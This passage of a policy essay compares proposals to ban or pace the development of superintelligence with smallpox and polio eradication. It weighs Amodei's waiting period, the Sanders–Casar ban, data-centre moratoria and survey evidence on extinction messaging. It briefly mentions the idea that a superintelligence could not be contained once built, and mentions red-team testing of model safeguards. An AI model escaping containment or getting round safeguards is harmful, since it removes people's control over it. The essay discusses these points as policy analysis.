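Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, combines the two strategies. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. The evaluators would be outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has already begun working with some.

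The narrowest element is the speed limit, under which a company would have to wait after finishing a new model before using it to help build a stronger one. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), but Anthropic adopted 14. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model from November to January to work on safeguards.

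Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants to keep existing legal protections. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that federal law should set minimum standards, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

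Amodei's plan resembles Mexico's diagonal approach in that it uses an urgent problem, the fear of runaway self-improvement, to justify audits and inspectors. But Mexico's vaccination register served every child, whereas Amodei's inspectors would work only at the companies that build the most advanced models.

### Could a ban ever end?

Smallpox eradication paid for itself because governments could stop vaccinating. According to Gavi's *From smallpox to mpox*, all routine vaccination had ended by the late 1970s, except for American military personnel. This was safe because the virus could not reappear by itself once the last chain of infection had broken. A ban on superintelligence would have to be enforced indefinitely, because people will still know how to train AI systems and any group with enough chips could try. In disease control terms, a ban could achieve elimination, which requires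 continued control measures, but not eradication.

Enforcement might also become harder. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given capability halves every year as methods improve. After ten years, a project that once filled a giant data centre would need about a thousandth of the equipment, and inspectors would have to watch thousands of sites instead of a few dozen. The cost of smallpox eradication also rose towards the end, but it stopped once the disease was gone, whereas the cost of inspection could keep rising.

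A ban on building superintelligence could be undone by a single evader, much as smallpox in Brazil forced Uruguay to keep vaccinating. A single failure of the ban might be far worse, though. Smallpox teams could vaccinate around an imported case, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody could contain a superintelligence once it was built. If the chance that someone evades the ban is 1 per cent a year, the ban has a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 61 per cent chance of lasting fifty. At 5 per cent a year, those chances fall to 60 and 8 per cent.

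Supporters can reasonably reply that even smallpox did not end completely. Two laboratories still hold the virus, and Think Global Health's *Smallpox Biosecurity in a New Era of Technology* calls for new countermeasures more than 40 years after eradication. A ban also need not be permanent. Casar wants to restrain self-improvement until there is better control of the situation, and a few decades might be enough for researchers to learn how to build such systems safely. On that view, a ban is useful even if it eventually fails.

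A ban has less need of an end point than smallpox eradication did because, like measles control, it brings benefits every year it holds. World output is about $100 trillion a year, so losing it for ever would equal a loss of about $2,000 trillion today at 5 per cent interest, not counting any lives lost. Lowering the yearly chance of that loss by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth about $2 trillion a year.

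The benefits forgone could be of similar size. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of a complete halt would lead to millions of deaths that AI could have prevented. A ban limited to superintelligence would lead to fewer of these deaths if weaker systems could do most of the medical research. Disagreements about a ban are therefore often disagreements about how likely disaster is and how much good less capable AI can do.

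### Does extinction risk crowd out present harms?

Critics of eradication said that campaigns took staff and money from clinics, and critics of the extinction debate make a similar charge. In 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Talk of extinction could make present harms seem small to people, or it could divert money, staff and legislators' time from those harms.

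In 2024, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online survey experiments to test how headlines about AI affect people's views. The 10,800 participants were mostly American, and 1,500 were British. Some read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a uniform newspaper style so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

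Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the researchers' 69 registered hypotheses.

| Rating | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
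| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take extinction more seriously but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

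Only the fall of 0.42 points fits the critics' prediction, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. The third study, with 4,800 participants, did not replicate it. Judging by the published significance level, the third study can rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi therefore have good evidence against a large effect on individuals, but a small one remains possible, especially since reading five headlines once is a much weaker influence than years of news coverage.

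The experiments did not test what happens in institutions, which is closer to what critics of disease campaigns complained about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which goes further than the data.

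*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses the institutional version of the charge, in which critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI and so distracts from real harms. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and may explain the talk of extinction too. More investment also doesn't necessarily mean less attention to harm. The paper concedes that technology executives who oppose regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from present problems, though they might do so without mentioning extinction.

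Fears of extinction may also be too weak politically to crowd out much else. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about extinction had not produced sustained public mobilisation. Public concern rose more when campaigners talked about jobs, relationships and mental health, and the study tested such messages on 1,063 people. This helps to answer the charge that fears of extinction distract from other problems, but it is awkward for supporters of a narrow strategy, who want a precise and frightening target to attract support, as smallpox veterans said theirs did. The paper appeared almost a year before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, so public opinion may have changed since.

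A better test would follow the advice that polio researchers gave too late and collect data before the work begins. Evaluators would count the staff and money a regulator devotes to discrimination, fraud and child safety before it takes on extreme risks. They would count again a few years later and compare the change with that at a similar regulator that had not taken on the new work.

### Can the same institutions handle ordinary harms?

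Nigeria's polio staff could trace Ebola contacts because the work resembled what they already did. This suggests that AI institutions could also serve more than one purpose where the tasks are similar. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises a 2025 Senate bill that would set up a federal testing programme and fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing an advanced system without complying. Testers would imitate the tricks used to get round a model's safeguards, and outside assessors would check the results. A model with safeguards that fail these tests may help a swindler as readily as a terrorist, so the tests would be useful against both. The bill also calls for containment protocols and plans for possible nationalisation, which would do nothing about ordinary fraud.

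People who test models cannot see many ordinary harms. A hiring program may reject qualified women because of the data an employer gave it, even if the underlying model has passed every test. Someone has to examine the employer's decisions to find the problem. Polio surveillance had a similar limit, since it helped to track measles but not malaria.

Legal thresholds can also exclude ordinary harms. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A company would not normally have to report that its chatbot gave one patient dangerous medical advice. The law's defenders can reply that the state now has an office that receives reports, staff who learn to read them, and companies used to sending them. Legislators could lower the threshold later, much as Brazil's government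 added diseases to the vaccination programme that followed its smallpox campaign.

Britain has both narrowed and widened the work of its AI Safety Institute, which was built to test advanced models for extreme risks. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers also extended its work to some everyday harms by giving it a new team to study criminal misuse of AI, including fraud and child abuse images.

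Courts are the clearest example of a general service in this field, because a person injured by a product can sue regardless of the cause. Amodei wants to preserve this liability and add regulation. Mowshowitz agrees, because liability alone gives companies too little incentive to prevent the worst outcomes. A bankrupt company cannot compensate anyone for a catastrophe, and nobody could sue after human extinction. This argument supports some narrow rules even in a country with excellent courts.

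### What a ban needs before it can work

Malaria eradication depended on working clinics far more than smallpox eradication did, partly because smallpox was easy to recognise. Narrow AI measures likewise need competent institutions most where violations are hard to recognise.

Recursive self-improvement has no sign as clear as a smallpox rash, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act never defines it. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, points out that the text instead bans any system with a "precursor" trait that could lead to superintelligence. The six traits include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can already automate research and hack into computers, another listed trait, so by their own account the bill would outlaw models already in use.

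That may be what some supporters want, since the bill also pauses advanced development. But a regulator would still have to decide which systems have the trait. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could argue for months over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. The government would need estimates like METR's for every developer, and staff able to defend them in court.

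Other narrow measures are easier to police. In March 2026 Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. An inspector can see a building site, just as a vaccinator in a mass campaign did not need to diagnose anyone. But because the rule is so simple, it would also stop data centres meant for harmless uses. Amodei's waiting period is between these extremes in how hard it is to police. Counting the days is easy, but somebody inside the company has to check that nobody uses the new model for research in the meantime, which is one reason to have embedded evaluators.

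Sanders and Casar would address weak institutions by halting advanced AI development while the government builds a new department to regulate it. WHO could not halt malaria while governments built clinics. A pause would at least give the department time to find out what staff and powers it needs, but the government would need some of the department's expertise from the first day to enforce the pause.

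### Short forecasts and interim measures

Short forecasts for AI lead to an argument much like Walsh and Warren's for selective health care. Courts, schools and regulators take decades to improve, so someone who expects superintelligence within three years will want something that works sooner. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He notes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

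Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the economy adopts AI much more slowly than laboratories improve it, which leaves time to build resilience. Fast progress in laboratories does not refute this argument. But recursive self-improvement could happen inside a single company without hospitals or banks adopting anything, so slow adoption offers little protection against it.

Someone who expects disaster soon, though, has a reason to support whichever useful measure can take effect soonest, and that may not be a narrow one. A treaty may take longer to negotiate than a law requiring incident reports takes to pass. Health donors favoured narrow programmes, but American legislators have so far favoured systemic measures for AI. Three states have passed laws on safety plans, incident reports or audits, while bans on superintelligence, AI self-improvement and new data centres remain proposals.

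Anthropic introduced its 14-day wait without any legislation. Such a wait slows development more when the development cycle is shorter. If a company needs six months to build each new generation, 14 days adds about 8 per cent to the cycle, and 60 to 90 days adds a third to a half. If AI shortened the cycle to one month, 14 days would add almost half, and 60 to 90 days would make each cycle three to four times as long. The rule therefore has the most effect when AI is speeding up development, which is the situation it is meant for. These figures overstate the delay because they assume that the company makes no other progress towards the next model during the wait.

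Some AI proposals, like selective primary health care, have no set end date. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause under which the moratorium would continue until Congress passed a law expressly ending it. A divided Congress might keep it in force for years by failing to agree. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has a clearer end. It would last until the new department had its rules and review procedures in place, though the department would have some influence over how long that took.

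Commercial pressure creates the opposite risk, that interim measures end too soon or start out too weak. Anthropic's waiting period is less than a quarter of the shortest one its chief executive recommended, and Reuters links the difference to pressure from investors. The company has promised to delay training its next model further if its safety work is unsatisfactory in January. This condition is better than Walsh and Warren's because it depends on a result rather than on money becoming available, but Anthropic itself will judge whether the work is satisfactory.

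### Where the comparison breaks down

Nobody made money from smallpox, and the United States and the Soviet Union could both donate vaccine during the Cold War because neither wanted the disease to survive. AI developers, by contrast, have a large financial stake in their technology. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion while its chief executive called for caution. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and concludes that the industry should not regulate itself.

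Unlike the mosquitoes that became resistant to DDT, developers can also adapt on purpose, by lobbying against rules or moving their work to another country. Anthropic's record shows how weak good intentions can be against competition. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier, although Amodei had asked in September for a slower pace. Only two months had passed, so this may reflect how long a large company takes to change course more than a lack of sincerity on his part.

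In the history of primary health care, the closest parallel to a ban on superintelligence is probably UNICEF's conflict with the makers of infant formula. A ban would face a far larger industry, with customers who value its products. The smallpox campaign gives little guidance on how to win such a conflict.

Smallpox eradicators had a vaccine that doctors had used for more than 150 years, and they could count the deaths in the countries where they worked. AI researchers have no proven method for keeping a superintelligence under control, and the catastrophe they fear has not happened. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of outcomes such as human extinction at 5 per cent, but this figure is a guess about an unprecedented event.

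Yudkowsky and Soares want to forbid the work mainly because there is no proven remedy. A health officer with no vaccine would still isolate a patient with a deadly infection. Quarantine requires less knowledge than a cure, but it works only if everyone obeys it and officials can recognise the infection. Amodei thinks careful companies can develop the remedy while they build, as long as they slow down enough to test it. The history of smallpox doesn't help decide between these views, because the vaccine existed long before anyone proposed eradicating the disease.
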